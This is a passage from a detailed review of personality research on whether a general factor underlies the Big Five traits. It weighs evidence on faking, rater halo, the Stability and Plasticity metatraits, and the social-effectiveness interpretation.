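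A forced-choice test that gives everyone the same total score prevents a general factor from appearing. For five standardized scores with an average correlation *r*, the variance of the total is 5 + 20*r*. This variance is zero when everyone has the same total, so *r* must be −.25. The correlations would therefore be negative on average even if the GFP were real.

Newer scoring methods try to recover people's absolute levels. Lin (2020), in *Asking the Right Questions*, developed adaptive forced-choice tests using a Thurstonian model, which treats each choice as a comparison between the appeal of the statements, as in the equations above. To estimate someone's overall level, the test needs pairs in which that level does not cancel out. One way is to replace "I stay calm under pressure" with "I get upset easily", which has a negative loading on both emotional stability and enhancement. The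 difference in appeal becomes

.6 × (conscientiousness + emotional stability) + .70 × enhancement

This reveals whether the person is high on both traits, but enhancement now has twice the effect it has on a single ordinary item. The pairs that are most informative about a general factor are therefore also easy to fake.

Forced choice reduces faking but does not eliminate it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* found very small effects of faking for nearly every trait and type of study. The exception was conscientiousness among real applicants. Their conscientiousness scores were inflated by .35 standard deviations, not much less than the .45 that Birkeland and colleagues found. Two statements may be equally desirable in general but not for a particular job. An applicant for an accounting job can guess that "organized" is a better answer than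 "imaginative".

In the study of 3,980 candidates, some took a forced-choice version of the test. Their average scores differed less between selection and development than those of people who took the ordinary version, but the general factor was very similar in both formats. This is some of the better evidence for a GFP that does not depend on faking. However, such a factor could not have appeared if everyone's scores added up to the same total, so the forced-choice scores must have kept some information about people's overall level, and possibly some self-flattery.

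### Knowing what an employer wants

Some psychologists regard successful faking as a social skill, because an applicant who can tell what an employer wants may also be able to tell what a customer or colleague wants. If so, a general factor among applicants might still measure a real ability, similar to the social effectiveness that proponents of the GFP describe.

Klehe and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how well their 149 participants could identify what assessors were looking for. The participants took part in group discussions, gave a presentation, planned a schedule of events and answered questions about work situations, while trained observers rated their planning, leadership and cooperation. After each exercise, they wrote down what they thought it was meant to assess. Those who guessed more accurately scored higher on the ideal-employee factor (a standardized path of .54)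 and performed better in the exercises (.39).

The ideal-employee factor predicted performance at .29 when the model left out applicants' ability to identify the criteria, but at only .03 when the model included it. Flattering self-descriptions therefore predicted performance mainly because they reflected an understanding of the criteria. General mental ability and the tendency to monitor one's own behaviour did not predict the factor.

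The result supports the idea that faking involves a useful skill, but the exercises were a favourable test because the observers rated the same qualities that participants were trying to guess. Nobody measured performance in an actual job. In Ziegler and Buehner's study, the faking factor did not predict students' grades in a statistics exam, while conscientiousness did, at least in the control group. The two results are compatible, since social skill helps little in a statistics exam.

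Skill at faking may also depend less on social ability than one might expect. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, scored people on how closely their faked answers matched the ideal profile for a job, and found that other cognitive abilities largely explained the differences in their scores. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* modelled faking as a separate dimension in real applicants' answers, which had weak to moderate positive correlations with intelligence, mental speed and arithmetic. These results conflict with Klehe and colleagues' finding on general mental ability, perhaps because matching a profile is a different task from raising one's scores.

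Faking well may be a social skill, but it does not make people calm, diligent or kind. Applicants who know that an employer wants calm, diligent people can claim both traits without having them, and the resulting correlation between the two ratings would come from their knowledge of the job. People also have much less reason to use this skill in an anonymous survey, where there is no employer to impress.

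## Stability and Plasticity: two broad traits above the Big Five

Flattery, halo and faking can all explain why the correlations among the Big Five are positive, because each tends to push scores on several traits toward the desirable end at once. They explain less readily why the correlations fall into two groups. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability usually correlate more closely with one another than with extraversion or openness, and extraversion and openness correlate more closely with each other. Some psychologists therefore take an intermediate position, attributing the correlations to two real, separate broad traits with no general factor above them.

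### From alpha and beta to Stability and Plasticity

In 1997, John Digman gathered 14 correlation matrices, five from children and adolescents and nine from adults, and found the same two factors in all of them. He called the factors alpha and beta. Alpha combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and he thought it reflected successful socialization. Beta combined extraversion and openness, and he connected it with personal growth.

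DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, renamed the factors Stability and Plasticity. The names refer to a problem Stephen Grossberg had described, of how any system that processes information can work steadily and still change when its surroundings do. The researchers suggested that Stability depends on the brain chemical serotonin and Plasticity on dopamine, but they measured neither.

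In *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, DeYoung (2014) explains what the two traits might do. He treats a person as a system that pursues goals, compares the results with those goals and adjusts. Stability is the capacity to keep pursuing a goal when an impulse threatens to interrupt it. Emotional stability keeps fear and anger from disrupting the goal, conscientiousness keeps a person focused on distant goals, and agreeableness restrains impulses that would damage relations with other people. Plasticity is the tendency to explore, which means creating new goals, strategies and ways of understanding a situation. Extraverts explore mainly through action, while people high in openness explore mainly through thought.

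Suppose two people lose their jobs. One shows Stability by keeping calm, sticking to a budget and sending off an application every morning. The other shows Plasticity by calling strangers and considering a new trade. A person could easily do one without the other, so the theory gives no reason to expect people high on Stability to be high on Plasticity too. DeYoung even expects some tension between the traits, because a very stable person is less spontaneous and a very exploratory one may abandon plans that were working.

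### The two groups in self-ratings

Of the ten correlations among the Big Five, three are between Stability traits, one is between the two Plasticity traits, and six are between a Stability trait and a Plasticity trait. If the traits form two groups, the first four correlations should be larger than the other six. The table gives the average of each set for the largest meta-analysis and for three samples whose correlations appear in *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a post on Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index. Neuroticism is reversed throughout.

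| Data | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest meta-analysis, 212 matrices | .30 | .18 |
| DeYoung's 2006 sample, Big Five Inventory | .29 | .13 |
| Online sample, Big Five Inventory | .24 | .14 |
| Online sample, 100-item questionnaire | .16 | .18 |

If halo adds about the same amount to every correlation, and Stability and Plasticity are unrelated, the right-hand column is an estimate of halo, and the difference between the columns is what the two broad traits contribute. That difference is .16 in DeYoung's sample. It disappears on the 100-item questionnaire, where extraversion correlated .27 with agreeableness but only .13 with openness, so the groups that Digman found do not appear on every Big Five questionnaire.

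### DeYoung's study with four informants

In 2006 DeYoung tested whether these two groups of traits remain after removing individual raters' biases. He had reports from four informants on each of 490 people in a community sample, and he modelled each Big Five trait as what the four reports had in common. Neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness formed one factor, extraversion and openness formed another, and the two factors were uncorrelated. The parts of the ratings specific to each informant were strongly correlated across traits, as they would be if halo affected them.

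The informants used two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, made up of short phrases, and the Mini-Markers, a list of single adjectives. On the inventory, extraversion and openness correlated at .24, the product of their loadings on Plasticity (.59 and .40). On the Mini-Markers the loadings were .69 and .13, and the correlation was only .09. When DeYoung analysed both questionnaires together, leaving out whatever was specific to either, the correlation was .22. Even at .24, extraversion and openness share only 6% of their variance, and DeYoung himself calls Stability and Plasticity weak factors compared with the Big Five.

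Biesanz and West had used a similar design two years earlier, in *Towards understanding assessments of the Big Five*, with ratings by the participants themselves, their peers and their parents. They found no correlation between different traits across the three types of rater. Like Rushton, DeYoung attributes this to low agreement among the raters, and he notes that the Mini-Markers also produced less agreement and weaker correlations than the inventory. But a model of what raters share already accounts for their disagreement, so low agreement should make the estimated correlation less precise, not smaller.

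The choice of items is a more likely reason. Gerard Saucier designed the Mini-Markers to keep the correlations between the five traits low. DeYoung concludes that the list is biased against the broad traits. A critic can just as easily conclude that the inventory contains items that belong to both extraversion and openness.

The very low correlations that Chang and colleagues found across raters are compatible with two groups of traits. The averages of .03 and .04 cover all ten pairs of traits. If the six pairs from different groups did not correlate at all, the four pairs within groups would average .08 to .10, or roughly .13 to .25 after correction for imperfect agreement between raters.

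*Higher Order Structure of Personality and Mental Health* (2013) reports that the model with two broad traits held up in samples of 878 and 467 people, whether or not the researchers controlled for general mood and the effect of using a single method. Controlling for them reduced the high correlation between Stability and Plasticity, which suggests that mood and method had produced part of it.

### Digman's matrices analysed again

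*Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reports a reanalysis of Digman's 14 matrices with more suitable methods. In almost all of them, the two-factor model fitted poorly, gave an improper solution, or both. A solution is improper when it contains an impossible value, such as a negative variance. With three traits on one factor, each loading follows from the three correlations:

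(loading of conscientiousness)² = (its correlation with agreeableness × its correlation with emotional stability) ÷ the correlation between agreeableness and emotional stability

If conscientiousness correlates at .50 with each of the other two traits, and those two correlate at .20 with each other, the result is (.50 × .50) ÷ .20 = 1.25. The factor would have to explain 125% of the variance in conscientiousness, leaving −25% for everything else.

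Impossible values can arise by chance in small samples. Digman's samples averaged about 320 people, so a typical correlation could easily be off by .05 or .10. But chance is a poor explanation for a model that fails in nearly every sample, especially since Digman had reported generally excellent fit. Replication Index also reports that some of his original results could not be reproduced.

The model also fits ratings by a single person less well if it treats the two factors as independent. Schimmack's *More Madness than Genius* (Replication Index, 2022) reanalysed the university sample from the 2002 study. The Big Five correlations had the expected pattern, with .41 between agreeableness and emotional stability and .35 between extraversion and openness. But requiring Stability and Plasticity to be uncorrelated lowered the fit index from .989 to .972. The 2002 study had let them correlate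 without explaining why they should. Schimmack replaced that correlation with a factor for rating bias that influenced the scales directly. Stability and Plasticity were then independent, so in this case his analysis is compatible with DeYoung's view.

### Whether Plasticity is more than novelty seeking

Schimmack's main criticism is that nearly all the evidence comes from scale scores, and two scales can correlate because a few items belong to both traits. He proposes a stricter test. If one influence raises both extraversion and openness, it should affect all the narrower traits that make them up, and most of these should correlate positively.

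Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* applied this test to public data that David Condon and William Revelle had collected online from tens of thousands of people. It used measures of seven narrow traits of extraversion, such as sociability and assertiveness, and eight of openness, such as imagination and artistic interests. The extraversion traits all correlated positively with one another, as did the openness traits, so each set formed a coherent broader trait.

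Of the 56 correlations between the extraversion traits and the openness traits, 24 were above .10, 12 were below −.10, and 20 were close to zero. Fantasy and progressive attitudes tended to correlate negatively with the extraversion traits, while novelty seeking correlated strongly with all of them. In Schimmack's final model, the correlation between extraversion and openness was slightly below zero. He concluded that novelty seeking is a narrow trait that belongs to both, and that there is no Plasticity trait above them.

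DeYoung replied in the comments with an exploratory factor analysis of the same 15 traits, in which extraversion and openness correlated at .27. That corresponds to loadings of about .5 each on Plasticity. He objected that Schimmack had added cross-loadings and made other adjustments after seeing the data, and that some of the narrow traits came from the HEXACO model, whose designers had minimized correlations between its broad traits. He agreed that novelty seeking matters, but considered it a direct sign of Plasticity because it is a tendency to explore.

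Novelty seeking cannot fully explain the difference between the two results, because DeYoung's analysis also let it belong to both traits (it correlated .63 with the extraversion factor and .50 with the openness factor), and the .27 remained. The rest of the difference must come from Schimmack's other adjustments or from the way DeYoung's method positions the factors. Schimmack asked DeYoung to list in advance which narrow traits are good indicators of extraversion and openness, so that a model could be tested against them. That would be a fairer test than either analysis, because neither man could adjust the model to suit the answer he expected.

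Schimmack's 2019 post includes a similar test with single items. If extraversion and openness correlate at .24, then in a model that treats them as independent, an openness item that loads .6 on its own trait should also load about .14 on extraversion (.6 × .24), and most other openness items should have similar loadings. On the Big Five Inventory, Schimmack found only one openness item that loaded on extraversion, and the loading was negative, so extraverts were slightly less likely to enjoy reflecting. However, he had fixed most of the cross-loadings at zero, and the evaluative factor in his model, which influenced every item, could have absorbed a weak common influence.

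Stability has had difficulties too. Anusic and colleagues, whose model of halo included both broad traits, could not identify Stability when they modelled the Big Five as factors behind the items. Schimmack, a co-author, now says that they included Plasticity mainly because DeYoung, as a reviewer, pressed for it. DeYoung has posted his reviews, which recommend modelling halo and the two broad traits together.

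### Different effects on behaviour

If Stability and Plasticity are separate traits, they should predict different things, sometimes in opposite directions. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins predicted that people high in Stability would conform more and people high in Plasticity would conform less. Among 245 students, the path coefficients to conformity were .98 from Stability and −.48 from Plasticity.

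The path of .98 is suspicious because it makes Stability and conformity practically the same thing. The researchers measured conformity with impression management and lie scales, which other psychologists use to detect self-flattering answers. High scores on Stability and on conformity may therefore both reflect a wish to look good.

The negative path from Plasticity is also doubtful, because extraversion and openness were almost unrelated to the conformity scales, with correlations between −.13 and .04. The model can reproduce a correlation of zero only if the two paths cancel. This happens when Stability and Plasticity correlate at .49:

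.98 × .49 − .48 = 0

If rating bias produced the correlation between Stability and Plasticity, it also produced the apparent nonconformity of people high in Plasticity. In Schimmack's reanalysis, which allowed for rating bias, the path from Plasticity to conformity was −.06. The 95% interval ran from −.39 to .26, so the sample is too small to rule out a real effect.

*Metatraits of the Big Five differentially predict engagement*, a study of 307 adults, avoids some of these problems because several informants rated each person's traits. The researchers related these ratings to how often people performed many everyday acts. People high on Plasticity did more of these acts, and people high on Stability did fewer. A general factor that raised both traits could not easily produce these opposite relations.

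But the traits within one group do not always predict outcomes in the way their shared broad trait would. In a 2010 study by Jacob Hirsh, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism all predicted greater concern for the environment. If Stability explained these links, neuroticism should have predicted less concern.

### Three controls at once

In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact*, DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried to answer the objections together. They used meta-analytic data along with American and Croatian samples, and included both ratings on trait words from everyday language and Big Five questionnaires. Pham's *Stability and Plasticity*, a University of Minnesota notice about the study, mentions both self-reports and peer reports. The researchers controlled for acquiescence, rater bias and items that blend two traits, each of which could make the Big Five correlate artificially.

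They removed acquiescence by ipsatization, which means expressing each answer relative to the same person's average answer. Suppose Anna and Ben rate statements from 1 to 5, and the set is made up of opposite pairs such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". Whatever their personalities, their averages should be close to 3, because the opposites cancel. If Anna's average is 3.5 and Ben's is 2.5, Anna agrees more readily. If Anna marks 4 for "is talkative" and Ben marks 3, each is .5 above their own average, so they receive the same score. Researchers often also divide by the standard deviation of the person's answers, so that people who mark only 1s and 5s can be compared with people who stay near the middle.

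Ipsatization, which subtracts each person's average answer, does not remove flattery from a balanced questionnaire, because accepting praise and rejecting criticism leaves that average close to 3. On a list with more compliments than criticisms, flattering answers raise the average, so subtracting it would remove some of the flattery along with part of any real general trait. Acquiescence was probably the least important of the three problems. In Schimmack's model of the 100-item questionnaire, no scale loaded above .12 on acquiescence, so it could add only about .01 to any correlation.

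DeYoung and his colleagues used several raters to control for halo and other rater biases. They controlled for blended items with exploratory factor models, which let each item load on more than one trait. Combining these two controls is the main advance. Richardson and colleagues allowed cross-loadings but had only self-ratings, which contain halo. Studies with several raters have mostly used scale scores, which blended items affect in the same way for every rater.

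With all the controls applied together, the Big Five still correlated, and the correlations formed the usual two groups, Stability and Plasticity. The two did not consistently correlate with each other, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as some evidence against a general factor.

This is the best evidence so far that the two broad traits are not simply products of measurement, though it comes from the theory's main proponent and leaves two difficulties. First, raters may share an opinion of someone or use different words for the same behaviour, and adding raters removes neither problem. Second, the exploratory models do not determine a single set of correlations, because an analyst can change the angles between the factors without affecting fit. At right angles the factors are uncorrelated and the items have more cross-loadings, while at narrower angles some of those cross-loadings become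 correlations between traits. DeYoung himself noted in his reply to Schimmack that one can always fit a model with uncorrelated factors. The choice of rotation is a less convincing explanation for why the same two groups appear in English and Croatian and with different kinds of measures.

### What two separate traits mean for a general factor

A general factor above Stability and Plasticity requires them to correlate, because their correlation equals the product of their loadings on it. If the correlation is zero, at least one of the loadings must be zero, and the factor is not general. (If it is positive, the two loadings still can't both be determined from it.)

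The correlation between Stability and Plasticity may not be exactly zero. DeYoung found none in 2006, and the 2026 study found no consistent one, but the 2013 meta-analysis estimated it at .33 after allowing for rater bias, and at .11 for raters who had known the person for 20 years. If a Big Five trait has a loading of .5 on Stability or Plasticity, and both load equally on the general factor, the share of the trait's variance that the general factor explains is .25 times the correlation. That is 8% when the correlation is .33 and 3% when it is .11. Rushton and Irwing's model implied between 14% and 27%.

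Evidence for Stability and Plasticity can count against the GFP, even though proponents usually place the two traits between it and the Big Five. If kind people are also diligent because both qualities depend on controlling impulses, a general factor is not needed to explain that correlation. It is needed only for correlations such as the one between diligence and curiosity, which are smaller in most questionnaires and shrink further when several people do the rating. A single GFP score would also hide the difference between the two traits, since a steady person with little curiosity and an adventurous person who never finishes anything could score the same.

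## Social effectiveness as a real common trait

Proponents of the GFP argue that steady people also tend to be curious and outgoing because people who deal well with others learn to behave in ways that count in their favour on all five traits. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Petrides (2016), in *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) as social effectiveness*, conclude that this is the most plausible reading of the evidence. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP by Considering Evidence from Research*, describe social effectiveness as the motivation, tendency and ability to behave in socially desirable ways, which helps people get along with others and reach their goals.

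### The argument step by step

Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, start from emotional intelligence, which they define as knowledge of emotions and social processes together with the ability and motivation to use it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People differ in emotional intelligence.
2. Emotional intelligence affects behaviour in all five domains. People who have it keep calm, get on with others, seem reliable and are not too rigid to try something new.
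3. Questionnaires record this behaviour, so scores on the five traits correlate in the desirable direction.
4. Other people notice the behaviour too, so high scorers gain a good reputation, which helps them find partners and jobs.

Van der Linden and colleagues think a general capacity regulates how temperament shows itself. Suppose two people are equally prone to anxiety and both have to give a speech at a wedding. One rehearses, admits to being nervous and gets a laugh. The other cancels that morning. The second will look more neurotic, less reliable and less sociable, although they have the same temperament. On this account, the same holds for anger, impulsiveness and rigidity. Each trait still has causes of its own, so somebody can be friendly and lazy, and the GFP does not make the Big Five redundant.

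The theory also gives a single explanation for a pattern found across many outcomes. Job performance, self-esteem, burnout and many mental disorders relate to the Big Five in much the same way, with neuroticism related to each in one direction and the other four traits in the opposite direction. Without a general factor, psychologists need a separate explanation for each trait. But where people report the outcome themselves, as they do with self-esteem, a tendency to describe oneself favourably would explain the pattern just as simply.

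The second step is the weakest. Social skill should matter most for agreeableness and extraversion, the two traits that are mainly about other people, but in the largest meta-analysis, conscientiousness and emotional stability load slightly higher on the general factor. The link to openness is also weak, since a person can be socially skilled without any interest in ideas.

### Comparing total scores

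The fourth step requires other people to see the GFP, and multi-rater studies found little sign of it. Van der Linden and colleagues object that these studies control for rater agreement on the Big Five, where the GFP is already partly present, and so remove it before testing for it. They prefer to calculate one GFP score from a person's self-ratings and another from an acquaintance's ratings, then correlate the two. Studies that do this report substantial agreement.

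Such agreement does not require a general factor. Suppose that the Big Five are completely unrelated, and that a person and a friend agree at .40 on each. The total of the person's five scores and the total of the friend's five scores then correlate at

(5 × .40) ÷ 5 = .40

although there is nothing general to agree about. A better test is whether one rater's score on a trait correlates with another rater's score on a different trait. This requires no control for the Big Five, so the objection does not apply to it, and those are the correlations that Chang and colleagues put at .03 and .04.

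### Classmates, teachers and interviewers

Evidence about a person avoids part of this problem if it comes from people who never filled in a personality questionnaire about them. Van der Linden, Scholte and colleagues (2010), in *Classroom ratings of likeability and popularity are related to the Big Five*, asked 512 Dutch pupils, aged 14 on average, to rate themselves on 30 adjectives and to name classmates who fitted eight descriptions. Being named as most liked, a best friend, cooperative or humorous counted towards likeability, and being named as a leader, most popular, physically aggressive or aggressive in relationships counted towards popularity.

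| Self-rating | Likeability | Popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GFP, with this sample's loadings | .33 | .27 |
| GFP, with loadings from the largest meta-analysis | .25 | .13 |
| Extraversion | .37 | .37 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | .00 |
| Emotional stability | .13 | .10 |
| Openness | .06 | .04 |
| Conscientiousness | .01 | −.15 |

The researchers concluded that the GFP is unlikely to be a mere artefact, because flattering self-ratings on a questionnaire would not make classmates name a student as a friend. But extraversion alone did better than either version of the GFP. In this sample the general factor was mostly extraversion, which had a loading of .79, compared with .05 for conscientiousness.

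Reinout de Vries reanalysed the data in *No support for a General Factor of Personality in a reanalysis* (2011). He could fit a GFP only by making it identical to extraversion, and it added nothing to extraversion in predicting likeability. Van der Linden disputed the reanalysis and its conclusions in *The General Factor of Personality and peer-rated social status* (2011), but the correlations in the table support de Vries. The study is good evidence that classmates like outgoing pupils. But if social effectiveness raised all five traits and made people likeable, conscientious and open pupils should also have been somewhat better liked than others, and they were not.

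*Using teacher rated sociability and social effectiveness to predict the general factor* (2024) reports two studies in which teachers' ratings of adolescents predicted the GFP in the same people's self-ratings as adults. The effects were small, but neither cognitive ability, which the first study measured, nor response biases explained them. The paper suggests that social effectiveness may be too narrow a definition of the GFP.

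Dunkel, Nedelec and Van der Linden (2015) found something similar in a large American study that interviewed people four times between adolescence and adulthood. Ratings from the interviews had small but reliable associations with later self-rated personality, mainly through the GFP, and these remained after the researchers controlled for how candid the person had seemed. Both results are hard to explain if the GFP is only a product of how people fill in questionnaires.

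### Strangers watching short videos

A 2021 study tested whether strangers would see a general factor. Researchers filmed 366 American undergraduates describing themselves, their home town, their plans and their hobbies in interviews of about two minutes. Four students at another university watched each video and rated the person on the same 50 Big Five items that the person had answered.

The strangers' ratings produced neither a GFP nor a Stability factor. In the students' own ratings, a single factor fitted almost perfectly, with a fit index of .99, although conscientiousness did not load significantly on it. In the strangers' ratings, the index was .78, far below the usual threshold of .95. Leaving out emotional stability, on which the strangers agreed least, reduced it to .57. A model with Stability and Plasticity gave an impossible negative variance for Stability. The traits correlated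 even more strongly in the strangers' ratings than in the self-ratings, but the correlations were too uneven for one factor. For example, extraversion and emotional stability correlated much more strongly than a single factor could explain.

The researchers then computed GFP scores for both sets of ratings with fixed weights from the largest meta-analysis. These scores correlated at .27. The correlation could reflect agreement about social effectiveness, but it could also come from the separate traits, because the scores combine all five and the strangers and students agreed modestly on four of them. They did not agree at all on emotional stability. Instead, the strangers tended to rate students as more emotionally stable when the students had rated themselves as more extraverted.

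The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because two minutes of talk about hobbies give people little chance to show reliability or patience. However, a first meeting with a stranger ought to reveal social effectiveness better than any other quality.

The same study tested an evolutionary version of the theory, in which a high GFP suits lasting relationships. People who grow up in safe surroundings are supposed to gain most from such relationships, while those who grow up in harsh surroundings gain more from quicker returns. Students who remembered being close to their fathers had a higher GFP in their self-ratings (path coefficient of .21) but not in strangers' ratings. Stress in the childhood neighbourhood was not significantly related to the GFP in either set of ratings. People who see themselves favourably may also remember their childhoods favourably, which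 would explain why the link with fathers appeared only in the self-ratings.

Hengartner and colleagues look to animals for support. They place sociable, cautious animals at the high end of a dimension similar to the general factor, and bold, aggressive ones at the low end. This pattern matches agreeableness and conscientiousness better than extraversion, since boldness is part of extraversion. They acknowledge that a study of chimpanzees, orang-utans and rhesus macaques found no general factor, which they attribute to the study's method.

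### Emotional intelligence and ego-resiliency

If the GFP is social effectiveness, it should overlap with other measures of social effectiveness, such as emotional intelligence. Psychologists measure emotional intelligence in two ways. In trait questionnaires, people rate how well they deal with emotions and with other people. In ability tests, they solve problems, such as identifying what somebody else is feeling, and their answers are scored. In a meta-analysis of 142 data sources and 36,268 people, van der Linden and colleagues found that the GFP's overlap with emotional intelligence differed greatly between the two types of measure.

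| Measure of emotional intelligence | Correlation with the GFP |
|---|---|
| Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (self-ratings, broad) | 1.00 (set by the researchers) |
| All self-rating questionnaires | .86 |
| Wong and Law scale (self-ratings, mainly understanding and regulating emotions) | .56 |
| Ability tests | .28 |

With the first questionnaire, the model gave impossible values until the researchers treated the GFP and trait emotional intelligence as one factor. They concluded that the two may be the same.

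These are correlations between estimated factors, which are larger than correlations between scores. Based on the observed correlations in the meta-analyses, the total of the five trait scores would correlate at about .53 with scores on a trait emotional intelligence questionnaire and about .17 with scores on an ability test. The overlap is smaller for the ability test, which comes closer to measuring emotional skill itself, even though this skill produces the GFP according to the theory. Trait emotional intelligence is defined as how people perceive their own effectiveness, so an overall good opinion of oneself would raise it along with the Big Five.

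Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the ability tests are flawed, since the scores partly reflect vocabulary and stereotyped ideas about emotions. That may explain why the correlation is only .28, but if the tests are flawed, the theory lacks a good objective measure of social effectiveness. The meta-analysis also included no ratings by other people and no measure of social desirability. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Trait Emotional Intelligence* (2017) used twin data to estimate heritability at 53% for the GFP and 45% for trait emotional intelligence, but, as with the Japanese twins, the figures do not show what people inherit.

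Ego-resiliency, a related idea from the psychologist Jack Block, is the ability to tighten or relax self-control to suit the situation. Dunkel and colleagues estimated its correlation with the GFP at .93, using a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 15,609 people. But the correlations in their model came from only seven to nine samples for each trait, with 4,090 to 4,732 people. Those correlations average .45, while the ones the paper quotes for the full meta-analysis average .39, so the full set would probably have given an estimate below .93. Nearly all the data were self-ratings, and Dunkel and colleagues say the true overlap may be significantly lower.

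Their second study is more informative because other people judged the resiliency. Block and Jeanne Block had followed a group of children from the age of three or four. At each stage, three to six teachers, examiners or interviewers sorted descriptions on cards by how well they fitted the child. At 23, the participants described themselves on three Big Five measures, and Dunkel and colleagues extracted a GFP from each. The table gives the average correlation between these three factors and the resiliency others had judged at each age. The first stage had 157 participants, and most of the later ones had about 100.

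| Age at which others judged resiliency | Average correlation with the self-rated GFP at 23 |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | .08 |
| 7 | .19 |
| 11 | .22 |
| 14 | .42 |
| 18 | .39 |
| 23 | .45 |

The researchers then used a model that separates the part of resiliency that is stable across all ages from the part specific to each age. The stable part correlated at .85 with a factor common to the three GFPs, or at .66 (95% interval .38 to .94) without the ratings made at 23. The stable part is only a small share of any one rating, since resiliency at three or four correlated at just .09 with resiliency at 14. The table is therefore a better guide than these figures to how a particular child will turn out.

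Observers' ratings of the participants from age 14 onward agreed moderately with how the participants later rated themselves. This is some of the best evidence for a GFP that other people can see. But the judges were already partly rating the Big Five. The cards that best represented a resilient adult included "has warmth, capacity for close relationships", "is productive, gets things done" and "calm, relaxed in manner". For children, one of the cards described being curious and open to new experiences. Resiliency was therefore close to a total of desirable traits, and two such totals can correlate because raters agree on the separate traits.

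### What a social desirability scale measures

Block had applied ego-resiliency to an earlier version of the same dispute. In the 1960s, psychologists argued about what explained the first factor of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about psychological problems. Samuel Messick and Douglas Jackson attributed it to acquiescence and socially desirable responding. Block thought it was ego-resiliency. He argued that people who adapt badly become distressed more often, so they are being accurate when they describe themselves in undesirable terms.

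Social desirability scales, which are supposed to settle such questions, have the same ambiguity. The Marlowe–Crowne scale has 33 true-or-false statements that are meant to be too good to be true, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who answers "true" may be exaggerating, or may be unusually willing to admit mistakes.

This matters because researchers test the GFP by holding scores on such a scale constant. Suppose that two traits each load .5 on some common influence and therefore correlate at .25, and that the desirability scale loads .6 on the same influence. The scale then correlates at .30 with each trait, and holding it constant gives

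(.25 − .30 × .30) ÷ (1 − .30 × .30) = .18

The common influence may be self-flattery, most of which the control failed to remove, or real good conduct, in which case the control removed part of a real trait. The calculation is the same either way, so the drop from .25 to .18 cannot show which explanation is right. The small drop that Musek found is ambiguous for the same reason.

Dunkel and van der Linden (2014), in *Evidence for the general factor of personality as social-effectiveness*, combined several measures of the GFP into one composite and several measures of social effectiveness into another. The two composites shared more than half their variance after the researchers controlled for socially desirable responding. The overlap therefore can't consist only of the self-flattery that desirability scales detect, but it may include self-flattery that they miss.

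The 2021 video study gives some support to the view that the GFP is a product of evaluation. Students who scored high on the Marlowe–Crowne scale rated themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, but their scores had almost no relation to the GFP in the strangers' ratings (.03). If the scale measured real good conduct, the strangers might have noticed some of it. Adding the scale to the model of self-ratings also worsened the fit, which the researchers attributed partly to weaknesses in the scale.

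In their 2021 review, van der Linden and colleagues say that social desirability in questionnaires mostly reflects real personality differences, because controlling for response bias strengthens the GFP's relation to job performance. Their example does not test this. It removes the GFP from extraversion, and extraversion's small relation to performance then disappears. That may show that extraversion predicts performance through what it shares with the other traits, but it does not show what they share.

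They also argue that neutral wording shrinks the GFP because it takes the socially effective content out of the items. Both theories predict this shrinkage, so it can never count against their theory. Pettersson and colleagues' findings with adjectives are harder to explain this way, because people who scored low on the factor in that study accepted unflattering words for opposite kinds of behaviour.

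### Effective, well regarded or pleased with oneself

In *Self-report based general factor of personality as socially desirable responding*, Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2016) measured three possible sources of the GFP in self-ratings: socially desirable responding, positive self-evaluation, and social effectiveness as judged by raters. All three contributed, and social effectiveness often explained the largest share. Because the three were correlated, the size of each share depends partly on how the analysis divides their overlap. Even so, these researchers, who are leading proponents of the GFP, found that the self-rated factor is a mixture.

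Judges' ratings do not fully separate social effectiveness from being well regarded, because a teacher who likes a pupil may also rate the pupil as good with people. PsyPost's *Early physical attractiveness predicts a more socially effective personality in adulthood* describes research by Dunkel and colleagues in which more attractive children had slightly higher GFP scores in middle adulthood. Attractive children may get more practice at dealing with people because others seek them out, or they may grow up with a better opinion of themselves.

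Studying pupils who move to a school where nobody knows them would help to tell these apart, because they keep their social skills but not their reputation. If the GFP is social effectiveness, it should predict how quickly they make friends there, even after accounting for extraversion and looks. Another test would be a course that improves people's social skills. Acquaintances who know nothing about the course should then rate the participants as more reliable and open-minded too, since the theory holds that social skill affects all five traits. If only the participants' own ratings rose, the course would have changed how they saw themselves.

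The theory must also specify whether effectiveness includes good intentions. In their meta-analysis, van der Linden and colleagues accept that people can use emotional skill to deceive and corrupt others, and that a high GFP need not mean a good personality. But a skilled deceiver is not kind or trustworthy, so skill alone does not explain why agreeableness should rise with the other traits. Adding the motivation to behave well, as Hengartner and colleagues do, solves this problem but turns one capacity into a combination of skill and goodwill. The theory must then explain why people who have one should tend to have the other.

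## What scores on the general factor predict

If the GFP is a skill in dealing with people, high scorers should do better at anything that depends on other people, such as a job. A score's predictive validity is its correlation with an outcome outside the test. Its incremental validity is how much it improves a prediction that already uses other scores.

A GFP score might predict how well people work even if there is no general trait. A flattering self-image might affect both the score and the outcome, or the score might add up five separate traits that each predict a little. Proponents argue that a mere artefact of questionnaires could not predict work performance, which is true of random error but does not rule out these explanations. It therefore matters who rated the outcome, and whether the prediction comes from what the five traits share or from what is specific to each.

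### Job performance

Along with their 2010 meta-analysis, van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker published a study in which the GFP was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance. They concluded that the factor has a substantive component. An employee's flattering self-description cannot directly affect a supervisor's rating, although a confident employee may impress the supervisor.

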